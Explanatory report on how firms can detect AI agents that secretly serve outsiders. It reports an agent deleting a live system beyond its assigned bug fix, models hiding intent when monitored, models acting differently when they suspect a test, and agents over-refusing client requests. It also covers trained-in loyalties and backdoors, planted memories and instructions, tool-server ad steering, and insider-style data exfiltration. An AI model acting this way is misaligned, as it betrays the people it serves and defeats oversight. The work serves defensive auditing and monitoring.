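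With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of audits, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. The revised AuditBench results put the best black-box tool at 58 per cent, so the add-on's advantage may be small. Still, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, all of which had been trained not to disclose their hidden behaviour.

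One weakness of the descriptions that matters for secret loyalties is that the add-on often makes a model report behaviours it does not have, usually ones from the add-on's own training. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately underperformed, 33 per cent of replies mentioned the underperformance, but so did almost 16 per cent of replies from comparison models without this behaviour. An auditor who relied on a single reply would make many false accusations.

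The add-on can also reveal what a model does without revealing why. One test model had learned habits that all served a single hidden goal, to get high scores from the system that graded it during training. The add-on brought out 16 of 52 habits, but the model never stated the goal. An auditor of a purchasing model secretly loyal to one foundry might learn that it gives too much weight to delivery times and is biased against new suppliers, and still not know that both habits benefit the foundry.

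The method works best when the behaviour was added to a clean model. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that were already present in the model from which they made all the copies, the share of correct descriptions fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent. A software vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model could therefore use the add-on to check its own changes, but the add-on would be a weaker test for a loyalty that came with the original.

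### What a customer can test

Most companies use a model through an interface that sends text to the supplier's computers and returns an answer. The supplier keeps the model's weights (the numbers set during training), activations and training data, so the company cannot record activations or attach an add-on, however skilled its staff are.

A customer usually cannot use the best black-box tools. These make a model write the user's messages or continue plain text, which requires control over the hidden markers that separate speakers, and commercial chat interfaces generally do not allow this. Sheshadri and colleagues designed their ordinary chat setting to resemble what most interfaces offer, so 35.5 per cent is a more realistic starting point for a typical customer than 58 per cent. Even the lower figure is an average over behaviours that are often easier to see than a loyalty.

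A clean result from such an audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. Suppose a company believes there is a 1 in 100 chance that its model has one, and it runs an audit that would find 35.5 per cent of such loyalties and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 1 in 150. If the audit resembles Lamerton and Roger's first three levels, where the auditor did not know the principal, the chance hardly changes.

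A company that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own computers can also record the model's activations and use the tools published by Sheshadri et al. and Shenoy et al. But it would need specialists to interpret the results, and a ready-made add-on works only for the base model it was trained on. The training data is often unavailable even when the weights are public.

Customers can still test how an agent behaves in their own line of business, for instance by changing only the name on a bid to see whether the agent treats it differently. Such tests need no access to the model's internals, and customers can often judge better than the developer who might benefit from a hidden loyalty.

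### How urgent is the problem?

No one has publicly confirmed a case of someone deliberately training a secret loyalty into a deployed model. Grok 4 is the nearest example, but no one has proven that its behavior was intentional. The loyalties studied in the laboratory are artificial, and the models are much weaker than those companies now use for important work. Lamerton and Roger's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and its loyalty often failed to appear in unfamiliar conversations. An attacker who wants to influence purchasing can also plant a memory or publish fake reviews without access to the model's training.

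But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there are none, since the available audits would probably have missed them. Researchers who studied hidden intentions in language models in January 2026 also found that detection collapsed in realistic settings. Even Lamerton and Roger's small project produced models that black-box auditors could not distinguish from normal ones without knowing the principal. Earlier research that they cite found that simple backdoors can take very little planted data, but a flexible loyalty is harder to train. Their comparison backdoor, which made a model profess love for the politician when given a set phrase, reached 100 per cent activation with a small fraction of the training that the loyalty needed to reach 70 per cent. This difficulty offers some protection against amateurs, but probably not against a government or a large company.

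One successful attack could also reach many organizations at once. Kwon and colleagues point out that models already serve military users on classified networks, write large amounts of software and increasingly help develop their successors. A secretly loyal model might pass its loyalty on to the models it helps develop.

The pump manufacturer should rule out a commission, a planted memory or an honest mistake before it suspects a trained-in loyalty. Developers and governments have more reason to act now, because they are more likely targets and can arrange access to the weights and training data. But a developer's own audit can be compromised, because whoever installed the loyalty may work at the company and may also be able to tamper with the model that does the checking. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend that governments get their auditing tools from a different source than the models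 they audit.

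## How can a firm test whether an agent's choices favour an outsider?

A firm can give an agent the same decision twice, change only who would gain from it, and see whether the agent chooses differently. This matched-pair test can reveal favouritism that comes from the model, a vendor's hidden instructions, a tampered tool or a planted memory. It works only if the favouritism affects the agent's choices, so it would not have exposed the email tool that secretly copied every message.

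### Changing only the name

Suppose the pump manufacturer suspects that its purchasing agent favours one foundry. The manufacturer takes a past order and copies everything the agent had to work with, including the bids, the standing instructions, the supplier database and the agent's memory. It then runs the agent on two versions of this copy in a test environment that delivers no emails. The versions differ only in the name on one bid, which is either the suspected foundry's or that of a control, a foundry of similar size and reputation that nobody suspects.

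The name has to change everywhere, including in email addresses, bank details and notes on past orders. Both versions also need the same delivery record. If the database shows that the suspected foundry delivers on time and the control does not, the agent has a good reason to prefer the suspected one.

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the manufacturer runs each version several times, say five, and records whether the bid usually wins. The repeated runs still count as one pair, because they all depend on the details of a single order.

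A bid's position in the list can also affect the agent's choice. In experiments with AI shopping agents, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 1.4 in August 2025 and by about 1.9 a month later. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced the effect to about 1.5. The manufacturer should therefore keep the bid in the same position in both versions of a pair, vary the position between pairs, and run both versions at about the same time.

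This test would not work on an employee, who would recognize a set of bids ranked yesterday even under another name, and would probably guess why it had come back. The manufacturer can restore its agent to the same starting state before every run, so that the agent never remembers the other version, and can run hundreds of pairs overnight. This advantage mostly disappears if a consultant runs the agent on a private account, because the manufacturer then has to send both versions to the consultant, who may recognize them as easily as an employee would.

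### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the manufacturer tests 200 pairs. The bid has the same result under both names in 158 of them. It wins only under the suspected foundry's name in 31 pairs and only under the control's name in 11.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 42 pairs in which the name changed the result. If the agent treated both names alike, these reversals would come from the model's randomness, and about 21 would go each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

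(31 − 11)² / (31 + 11) = 400 / 42 ≈ 9.5

The p-value is about 0.002, so an agent that treated both names alike would produce a split this uneven about twice in 1,000 such tests. Using the suspected foundry's name produced a net 20 extra wins in 200 cases, an increase of 10 percentage points.

The result is convincing if the manufacturer suspected this foundry before testing began, but much less so if it tested 50 suppliers and this one stood out. Even if the agent favoured none of them, the chance that at least one of 50 independent tests would look this uneven is about 1 in 10. The usual correction divides the significance threshold, 0.05, by the number of tests. With 50 suppliers the threshold becomes 0.001, so a p-value of 0.002 is no longer significant. The manufacturer can then test this foundry alone on 200 new pairs, using the 0.05 threshold again because there is only one suspect.

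Rare favouritism is much harder to find. If it appears in 1 per cent of cases, the manufacturer needs 299 randomly chosen tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it in every test is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. So even if 300 tests find no favouritism, the true rate could still be almost 1 per cent.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the manufacturer would recognize the one disloyal choice. In the example above, 11 of the 200 pairs went against the suspected foundry, presumably by chance, and chance probably moved about as many in its favour. If favouritism moved only another 1 per cent of pairs towards the foundry, the manufacturer would need roughly 9,400 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

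Carefully chosen cases work better than thousands of random ones. A hidden preference changes nothing when the foundry would have won anyway, so close contests are the most informative. Expensive orders deserve extra tests because an outsider has most to gain from them. If an agent favours the foundry only on orders above a million dollars, and these make up 1 per cent of all orders, 300 random cases will include about three of them, so testing 30 large orders would be far more informative.

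### Commercial steering by suppliers

The main evidence on measuring steering by a vendor that earns referral fees comes from the travel business. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) used matched pairs to measure how much an AI travel agent's sales messages influenced simulated customers.

Liu told a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to maximize its commission from recommending flight and hotel packages, and to write each traveller a sales message. A second model played the traveller and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how trustworthy the message was, and how risky and urgent the purchase felt. A fixed formula combined these ratings with the traveller's budget and the package's value to decide whether the traveller accepted. The same traveller also considered the same package with the sales message replaced by a plain statement of the price, commission rate and extras.

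| Model playing the traveller | Pairs | Accepted only with the sales message | Accepted only with the bare statement | Difference in acceptance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 143 | 12 | 1 | +7.7 points | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 143 | 5 | 0 | +3.5 points | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger sample | 270 | 8 | 0 | +3.0 points | 0.008 |

The first Llama result could not have been significant, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value above 0.05. Liu then ran the larger sample to test whether the effect was real, and the effect persisted.

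The experiment detected fairly small effects with fewer than 300 pairs, which is encouraging for a firm that wants to run such tests. But the experiment is weak evidence about how much real travel agents steer customers. Liu chose travellers who were close to the borderline between accepting and refusing, so the effect across all bookings would be smaller. The seller model also refused or hedged in 55.9 per cent of its messages, far above the 20 per cent limit Liu had set for a usable seller.

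More fundamentally, the two messages differ in more than their motive. An agent that aimed to serve the traveller would also write something warmer than a price list, and might gain just as many acceptances. Liu had a version of the seller with that aim, but did not include it in the paired test. The traveller also saw the same package both times, so the test could not detect an agent that picks whichever package pays it most. For the pump manufacturer, what the agent recommends matters more than how it words the recommendation.

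In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chat assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of participants chose one. When the researchers told the assistant to promote those books, 61.2 per cent did. Because they chose the sponsored books at random, the result can't be explained by those books simply being better.

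Only 22.3 per cent of the participants whom the assistant tried to persuade reported any bias. When the researchers also told the assistant to hide its intent, that share fell to 14.6 per cent, although 40.7 per cent of participants still chose a sponsored book. Buyers' impressions are therefore poor evidence that an agent is fair.

In both experiments, the researchers ordered the steering. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for it in tool servers already available to the public. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 open servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57 per cent). They collected 6,499 ads from the results of 226 of these servers. Only 9.3 per cent of the ads were explicitly labelled "sponsored", and 64.9 per cent of the links hid their destination.

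The study also included a paired experiment on 171 of the tools that return ads. The researchers sent each tool the same query repeatedly, then changed its topic or purpose, for example by turning a bare product name into a request to buy the product. Repeated queries returned almost the same ads, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by about 0.4 when only the purpose changed. A firm that tests its agent with general questions about castings might therefore miss paid links that appear only when the agent is ready to buy.

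Most of these ads are weaker evidence of favouritism than they appear. The largest identified group is affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission if someone buys. An operator can add such a link to an honest search result without changing the order of the results. Pouryousef and colleagues identified only 197 ads, on 9 servers, as paid items that the operator had inserted itself. Such items can change what the agent sees and in what order. But they could not examine almost 160,000 servers that require a login, which probably include vendors' private tools for business customers.

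A buyer may counter some steering by changing the request. In the experiments with sponsored airlines and payday loans, *Just Ask for a Table* found that adding about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's request removed the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models tested. The pump manufacturer could run each case with and without such an addition. If the favoured foundry ranks lower with the addition, hidden instructions are one possible cause, though a new format can also change a ranking that nobody has steered. Changing the request would probably do little if a tool leaves rival bids out of its results.

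### Favouritism found in released models

A model's own developer is an obvious candidate for a hidden beneficiary. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether 21 models from seven AI companies are lenient towards their own developers. They collected 206 negative news stories about the companies and asked the models about them in 25 ways, such as whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was.

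Some companies' scandals are worse than others, and some models are more favourable to everyone. Finke and Casper therefore subtracted the average effects of the model and the story, then estimated how much more favourable a model was when the story concerned its own maker. On their scale, 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means that a model is as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. The models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. These four results were significant after correction for seven tests, but those for Alibaba, Meta and Google were not.

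The pump manufacturer could use this method too. If its agent and several unrelated models all prefer the suspected foundry's name, the most likely explanation is the foundry's public reputation. If only its own agent does, the preference needs an explanation specific to that agent.

The test could not show why the four companies' models were biased. A company may have intended the bias or caused it by accident, for instance by training a model on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider it possible that the bias arose without anyone causing it. As with Grok 4, only an intended bias would count as a secret loyalty.

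An agent that secretly serves an outsider can also do worse work for people the outsider dislikes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase about the customer, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, one of which had no added phrase. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases without a sensitive phrase, and in 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

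That comparison is weak evidence on its own. If the 19 per cent comes from 250 programs, the number produced for each variation, a simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, but correcting for comparisons across 120 phrases would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0004. The pattern across phrases is more persuasive, since CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for the Uyghurs and Falun Gong as well as Tibet, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost never refused.

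CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage these customers. Chinese law requires AI services to follow official values, and training the model to do so may have also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its code. A customer in Tibet would get insecure software either way, but the test is not enough evidence for a firm to accuse DeepSeek of sabotage.

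### Keeping a client's secrets is a different kind of loyalty

Two studies from 2026 measure agents' "loyalty", but neither tests whether an agent secretly serves an outsider. In both, the tested agent is told whom it represents, and another party with opposing interests tries to get information or concessions from it.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents in scenarios such as the sale of a used car. The seller tells the agent to ask for $15,000 and keep the $12,000 minimum secret, and another model plays a buyer who pushes for the lowest price. An agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to pressure or hints that the seller is in a hurry. It also fails if it refuses reasonable requests from its own client, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

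Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20 per cent of cases. Three others, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54 to 75 per cent, mostly because they refused too much. These three leaked secrets in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for the nine models with low failure rates. A high failure rate in this test can therefore mean that an agent is too cautious to be useful, rather than that it is working for the other side.

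*Loyal Agents* uses a much larger set of 10,298 examples to measure how much private information an opponent can work out from the agent's reply, weighted by how damaging the information is. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 19 per cent. It also measures how often the agent still makes the right decision after someone adds manipulated evidence, such as a fake endorsement. Claude did so in 88 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84 per cent. The models might have made some of the wrong decisions even without the manipulation.

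Training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, against a model that tried to extract secrets cut its leakage from 37 to 6 per cent and raised its share of correct decisions from 59 to 71 per cent. Such training makes an agent harder for outsiders to exploit, but it assumes that the person giving the orders is legitimate. If a dishonest vendor writes the instructions, the same training could make the agent better at keeping the vendor's secrets from the customer.

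An agent with a hidden client could do very well in both tests. The pump manufacturer's agent might refuse to tell any bidder the highest price the manufacturer would pay, and still put the favoured foundry first every time. This discretion would even help the foundry, because its rivals wouldn't learn that price. An agent that tells every bidder the maximum price is careless but isn't favouring anyone.

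The confidentiality test can also check for a hidden client if it uses a matched pair. The manufacturer could have the suspected foundry and the control send the agent the same probing question about its budget, then compare the replies. If the agent repeatedly tells the suspected foundry more, the leak favours that foundry.

### Innocent preferences, recognized tests and unknown beneficiaries

A model may prefer a well-known brand, which could produce the same 31–11 split as a bribe. Using several equally well-known control foundries would help to tell the two apart, as would repeating the test with an empty memory, without the vendor's instructions or with a different model. If the preference disappears when the manufacturer clears the memory, the cause is probably something stored there. If it disappears only when the manufacturer changes the model, it probably comes from training, but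 the manufacturer still won't know whether anyone put it there on purpose.

The manufacturer can correct the ranking before it knows the cause. It can replace the foundries' names with codes, give the agent each foundry's delivery record separately, and restore the names after the agent has ranked the bids. This fails if the agent can recognize a foundry from the wording of its bid or a product number.

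An agent may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models suspected a test, for example of whether they would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic. In that experiment, suspicion may have increased the measured bias, because the models dismissed bad news about their maker. But at all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest models were the least partial, possibly because they were better at noticing the test.

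Finke and Casper suggest basing test questions on real ones. The pump manufacturer can do this because it has years of genuine orders with real part numbers and untidy attachments. It could also copy live cases as they arrive, alter the copies, and run them a few days later. Spacing out the runs also matters if a vendor hosts the agent, because the vendor could easily notice two nearly identical tenders arriving within a minute of each other.

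Testing is hardest when the firm does not know whose name to change. The manufacturer can test every foundry that bids, though it must then use the stricter threshold. It can also group foundries by owner, since a preference too weak to detect for one foundry may show up in the combined results for five subsidiaries of the same company. But the beneficiary may not be a bidder. An agent that steers orders towards castings made of a particular alloy could be serving the company that sells the alloy. Swapping the foundries' names would not reveal this, because every foundry that offered the alloy would gain equally.

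## What can an agent's activity records reveal, and with how many false alarms?

Matched-pair tests examine only an agent's choices. Its activity records also show what it read, which tools it used and where it sent data, so they can point to a beneficiary that nobody thought to test. Activity records might have exposed the email tool that copied every message, even though the agents using it chose honestly. Loyal agents also do strange things, though, and since nearly all agents are presumably loyal, they will produce most of the strange records.

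### Which signs carry over from human workers

Most of the FBI's warning signs of North Korean IT workers are mismatches between the several people behind one supposed employee. Some of these signs mean little for software. An agent's traffic comes from a data centre whoever it serves, it may work at 3 a.m. because someone scheduled it to, and it has no identity documents to check.

| Sign | In a hidden human worker | In an AI agent |
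|---|---|---|
| Location | The laptop and its user are in different places | Little value, unless someone uses the agent's account from outside its usual servers |
| Working hours | Activity fits another time zone | Little value |
| Identity papers | Stolen, rented or altered | None exist, though someone registered the agent and pays for it |
| Destinations | Screen recordings go to superiors abroad | Useful when the task does not explain the address |
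| Access | The worker opens files unrelated to the job | Useful when the task is narrow and written down |
| Accounts | Wages go to another person's bank account | An access key or referral link belongs to a stranger |
| Software | Remote-control tools | A tool server or skill that nobody approved |

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar ranking in *Signals in the Noise* after interviewing 14 experts about how to detect AI systems outside human control. They gave low value to continuous activity at an inhuman pace, because it is easy to mimic, and high value to unexpected outside connections and plausible justifications that conceal the true extent of what a system is doing. Their ranking concerns AI beyond anyone's control, but an agent with a hidden client may well need the same connections and justifications. No confirmed incident has tested the ranking.

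Even the useful signs have innocent explanations. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug and chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix, which took the service down for 13 hours. The agent went far beyond its task, though nobody was secretly directing it.

Agents also leave evidence that human workers do not. An investigator can search an agent's memory for entries that nobody at the firm wrote, look for instructions of unknown origin, and compare the agent's stated reasons with its actions. If the pump manufacturer's agent cites a foundry's delivery record, the database log should show that the agent opened that record. If the agent never opened it, the agent may have invented the reason afterwards, though models also do this without any hidden client.

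Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. However, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalized models for writing down bad intentions, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Suspicious reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but finding none is weak evidence that an agent is loyal.

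### What the firm has to record

In June 2026, CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* described how easily a desktop agent can take data out of a company. DTEX, a security company that specializes in insider threats, tested Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files and applications. In one test, researchers told the agent to summarize customer information from Salesforce and paste it into a draft email. In the other, the agent archived selected files and transferred them through the Cowork app. Each theft took 10 to 30 minutes to prepare and used simple prompts. The researchers needed no software flaw because the agent already had the user's access.

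A company might notice the downloads, but many employees download sensitive files every day. Without a record of the prompts, it may not be able to tell whether the employee ordered the transfer, a planted instruction caused it, or the agent misunderstood a harmless request. The company could then dismiss an innocent employee or leave a poisoned document in place for the next agent to read.

Records from the computer itself may not help detect an agent. DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them* describes one that moves the mouse and types, so its activity looks the same as the user's. In one investigation, DTEX had no direct technical evidence linking an employee to activity on a server. The employee's conversations with an AI tool supplied the missing context and led investigators to focus on the company's most sensitive data. DTEX sells this kind of monitoring,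 but the same reasoning applies to any product that keeps the prompts.

To see the signs described above, a firm needs to record:

- the agent's instructions, with the author and date of each change
- the material it read, including web pages and stored memories
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- the data that left the firm, and the address that received it
- the person who approved each action, or the rule that approved it automatically

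Without the arguments, an entry such as "queried the supplier database" does not show whether the agent looked up one foundry's delivery dates or copied every price. Recording the approver is useful because that person may be able to explain a suspicious payment. Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did* notes that Cowork's activity data distinguishes manual from automatic approval. But Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, so a recorded approval may mean only that someone clicked a button. The time between request and approval is also worth recording. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) included approvals that several people granted within seconds among its simulated signs of insider abuse.

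A firm needs a second record of outgoing data, made by something other than the agent. In the Postmark case, only the mail system's log would have shown the extra recipient.

Uber has built one of the few systems known to record most of this. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the local histories of three coding tools every hour and reconstructs each session, including the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. The program has been installed on more than 7,200 computers and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarize a support ticket, and the agent reads server login keys and then contacts a website. Ordinary security software records that a file was opened and a connection was made, but the session record also includes the user's request, which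 shows that the task required neither.

An hourly record helps investigators after a leak but often comes too late to stop it. By the time Uber's system found passwords and keys that employees had mistakenly given to agents, many of these secrets had already left the company's network. Uber therefore added a check that scans prompts for secrets and blocks them before they reach the agent.

Other firms can increasingly obtain session records from their suppliers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an export, available by August 2026, that combines prompts, responses and tool activity with a verified user identity. The export is a trial version for large business customers and excludes sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A product can have several kinds of log, so a firm should check which records it has.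 Anthropic's separate audit logs cover the past 180 days, but they identify conversations only by a code and omit their titles and contents.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

One common way to search activity records is to learn what is normal for each user and flag departures from it. This record of normal activity is a behavioural baseline. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, calculate a departure roughly as

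B = |x − μ| / σ

where x is the latest activity count, μ is its running average and σ is its usual spread. If the purchasing agent normally sends 40 emails a day with a spread of 5, a day with 60 emails scores 4. After each period, the new average is 92 per cent of the old average plus 8 per cent of the latest count.

A baseline works best when it accounts for routine activity. In Canale's simulations, baselines that ignored the time of day raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 bulk copies between data centres. Canale then set baselines for how much each account normally read from each table at each hour, and for the size of each copy. These found 29 of 39 cases of bulk data theft with no extra false alarms, though Canale designed them after seeing which cases the earlier methods had missed.

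Baselines suit an agent that does the same job every night, but many agents change their behaviour suddenly for good reasons. If the head of purchasing adds a line to an agent's standing instructions asking it to look for foundries abroad, the next day it may visit new websites, contact unfamiliar addresses and send more email. A supplier can also replace the model behind hundreds of agents overnight, and they all depart from their baselines at once. With the 8 per cent rule and one update a day, the baseline average takes about eight days to move halfway to the new level.

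A patient outsider can change the agent's behavior gradually. If the purchasing agent raises its daily email count by one every five working days, the average rises too, and the count stays within about half the usual spread of that average. After 250 working days, the agent would be sending 90 emails a day instead of 40, and no single day would have looked unusual. A loyalty trained into the model is present from the first day, so its effects are part of the normal baseline.

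A firm can reduce false alarms by starting a new baseline whenever the model, instructions or tools change, and by comparing agents that have the same version and task. If one purchasing agent out of 40 starts contacting a new server after an update, that agent deserves attention, but if all 40 do, the update is the more likely explanation. This comparison could expose a poisoned memory in one agent, but not a loyalty that all 40 share from training.

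A detector can also check whether a change makes sense. *MCPShield* (2026) uses a language model to score changes in a tool's behaviour from 1 to 5, and reserves high scores for changes that conflict with the tool's description or have risky side effects. A new web address alone does not count as malicious. A scoring model can itself change, so Li and colleagues fix the versions of the models and prompts in Uber's detector and repeat their tests before any update.

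### How well does detection work in tests?

Most of the 2026 studies of insider detection used simulated human employees, so their error rates are only a rough guide to what a firm would see with agents. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 200 people, 23 software services and about 415,000 log entries a day. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) had ten language models investigate employees in another simulated company. Li and colleagues tested their detector on real AI agents, but with staged tasks.

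| Study and method | Monitored | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, baselines alone | Simulated people and services | 56% of attacks | 317 a day |
| Canale, combined signs | Simulated people and services | 71% of attacks | 19 a day |
| Kausar and colleagues, two kinds of evidence required | 42 simulated employees | 84% of insiders | 0.2 per run |
| Kausar and colleagues, same approach on CERT data | 252 synthetic employees | 81% of insiders | 6.3 a day |
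| Flynt, ten language models | Synthetic employees | Both insiders scored | 1 to 39 of 48 innocent employees |
| Li and colleagues | 302 agent tasks | 28 of 42 attacks | 0 of 260 harmless tasks |

Canale also measured the share of attacks each method found when limited to ten false alarms a day. Baselines alone found 7 per cent, while the best method, which combined signs from several systems, found 71 per cent.

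This method gives each person, device and service a risk score, r. A new warning sign with weight w raises the score to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signs with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 produce a score of 0.7, enough for an alert. Signs that appear often get a lower weight. Part of each sign's weight passes to linked accounts, which helps when an attack moves between systems. The score halves every six hours because slower decay caused many more false alarms. The method therefore suits a fast attack better than an agent that leaks one price a week.

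The combined method found 97 per cent of attacks of the types that existed when Canale adjusted the rules, but only 30 per cent of attacks of ten types added later. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contain a staged attack, Canale's methods found the attackers' activity only once within the ten-a-day limit. Those records came from a single system, so there was little to combine. When Canale increased the number of people and the amount of traffic tenfold, the share of attacks that a similar method found within the limit fell from 62 to 32 per cent.

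Kausar and colleagues kept false alarms low by confirming an alert only when at least two kinds of evidence supported it and the combined weight of that evidence was high enough. An older-style system raised 33.7 false confirmed alerts per run and found 95 per cent of the insiders. The stricter system raised 0.2 and found 84 per cent, but took more than twice as long to confirm them. The stricter system also ignored routine events and compared employees with their peers, so the drop in false alarms was not due to the evidence requirement alone.

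Their test on CERT r4.2, a widely used set of employee records, is less reassuring than the figure of 6.3 false alarms a day suggests. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of 252 people, 70 of them insiders. If so, the system wrongly flagged about 42 of the 182 innocent employees (23 per cent) at least once in 501 days. Kausar and colleagues call the data real, but Canale and Flynt both describe it as synthetic.

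Flynt's study shows how an investigation can wrongly implicate the victim. The insider, Jax, telephones a colleague, Chris, and someone then logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still judged Chris suspicious. The other two cleared Chris because normal activity continued that day on Chris's usual devices. An agent with a planted memory could similarly cast suspicion on the employee who runs it.

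Flynt also found that a rule requiring two signs misses an insider who leaves only one. A third employee in the simulation did nothing wrong except put a password into shared code. A firm therefore needs exceptions for serious single events, such as an agent sending out the supplier database.

Uber recorded no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of just over 1 per cent, which could mean more than 100 false alarms in a day with 10,000 sessions. In actual use, Uber's analysts judged 34 per cent of the alerts true, 17 per cent true but harmless, and 49 per cent false. Many of the true but harmless alerts came from Uber's own security tests. The most common true alerts concerned exposed passwords and keys, so these figures provide little evidence about detecting agents that serve a hidden client.

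Firms may want a language model to read the alerts before a person does. Models in Canale's experiments dismissed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but also every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected. Attackers could get more attacks dismissed by writing cover stories into the records, for example that a team had authorized a program for an urgent repair. Agents write plausible explanations easily, so a monitoring model should not dismiss a serious alert because of the agent's own account. Canale's final system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. It found 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day in one set of simulations, and 57 per cent in another.

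### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose a large company runs 2,000 agents, 2 of which are disloyal. Its detector flags 90 per cent of disloyal agents and 2 per cent of loyal ones. On average it produces about 42 alerts:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alerts
- 1,998 × 0.02 ≈ 40 false alerts

Only about 4 per cent of the alerts are correct, even though the detector classifies about 98 per cent of agents correctly. Catching every disloyal agent would raise the share of correct alerts only to about 5 per cent. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

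The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of agents that are disloyal. Alerts for more common problems can be much more reliable. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1 per cent of 1,088 alerts correct. Those alerts covered attacks in general, often in organizations that had already begun to investigate an incident, so a firm could not expect the same precision from a search for disloyal agents.

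Analysts who see 40 false alerts for every two true ones will want exceptions, which might include ignoring uploads by the backup agent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions like this accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. If another agent later takes over the backup agent's account, the old exception may hide the new agent's uploads too. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date would limit this problem.

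### Adding up several signs

A likelihood ratio states how many times more often a sign appears among disloyal agents than among loyal ones. To combine independent signs, an investigator multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. In the example, there is 1 disloyal agent for every 999 loyal ones. The following ratios are invented, but they illustrate the calculation for a purchasing agent:

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds of disloyalty | Probability |
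|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The agent sends data to an unfamiliar address | 8 | 8 to 999 | 0.8% |
| It uses a tool that nobody approved | 6 | 48 to 999 | 4.6% |
| It cites delivery records it never opened | 5 | 240 to 999 | 19% |
| The address belongs to the favoured foundry's sales agent | 20 | 4,800 to 999 | 83% |

The 19 per cent means that if both disloyal agents showed the first three signs, about eight loyal ones would too, leaving the investigator with about ten suspects. The fourth sign matters most because it connects the agent to someone who benefits.

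The calculation is wrong if the signs are not independent. The unapproved tool may itself contact the unfamiliar address, for instance to check for updates. The first two signs then count as one, with a ratio of 8, and the first three together give a probability of less than 4 per cent instead of 19. Adding the fourth sign brings it to only about 44 per cent. Investigators should ask whether one ordinary event could explain several alerts before counting them separately.

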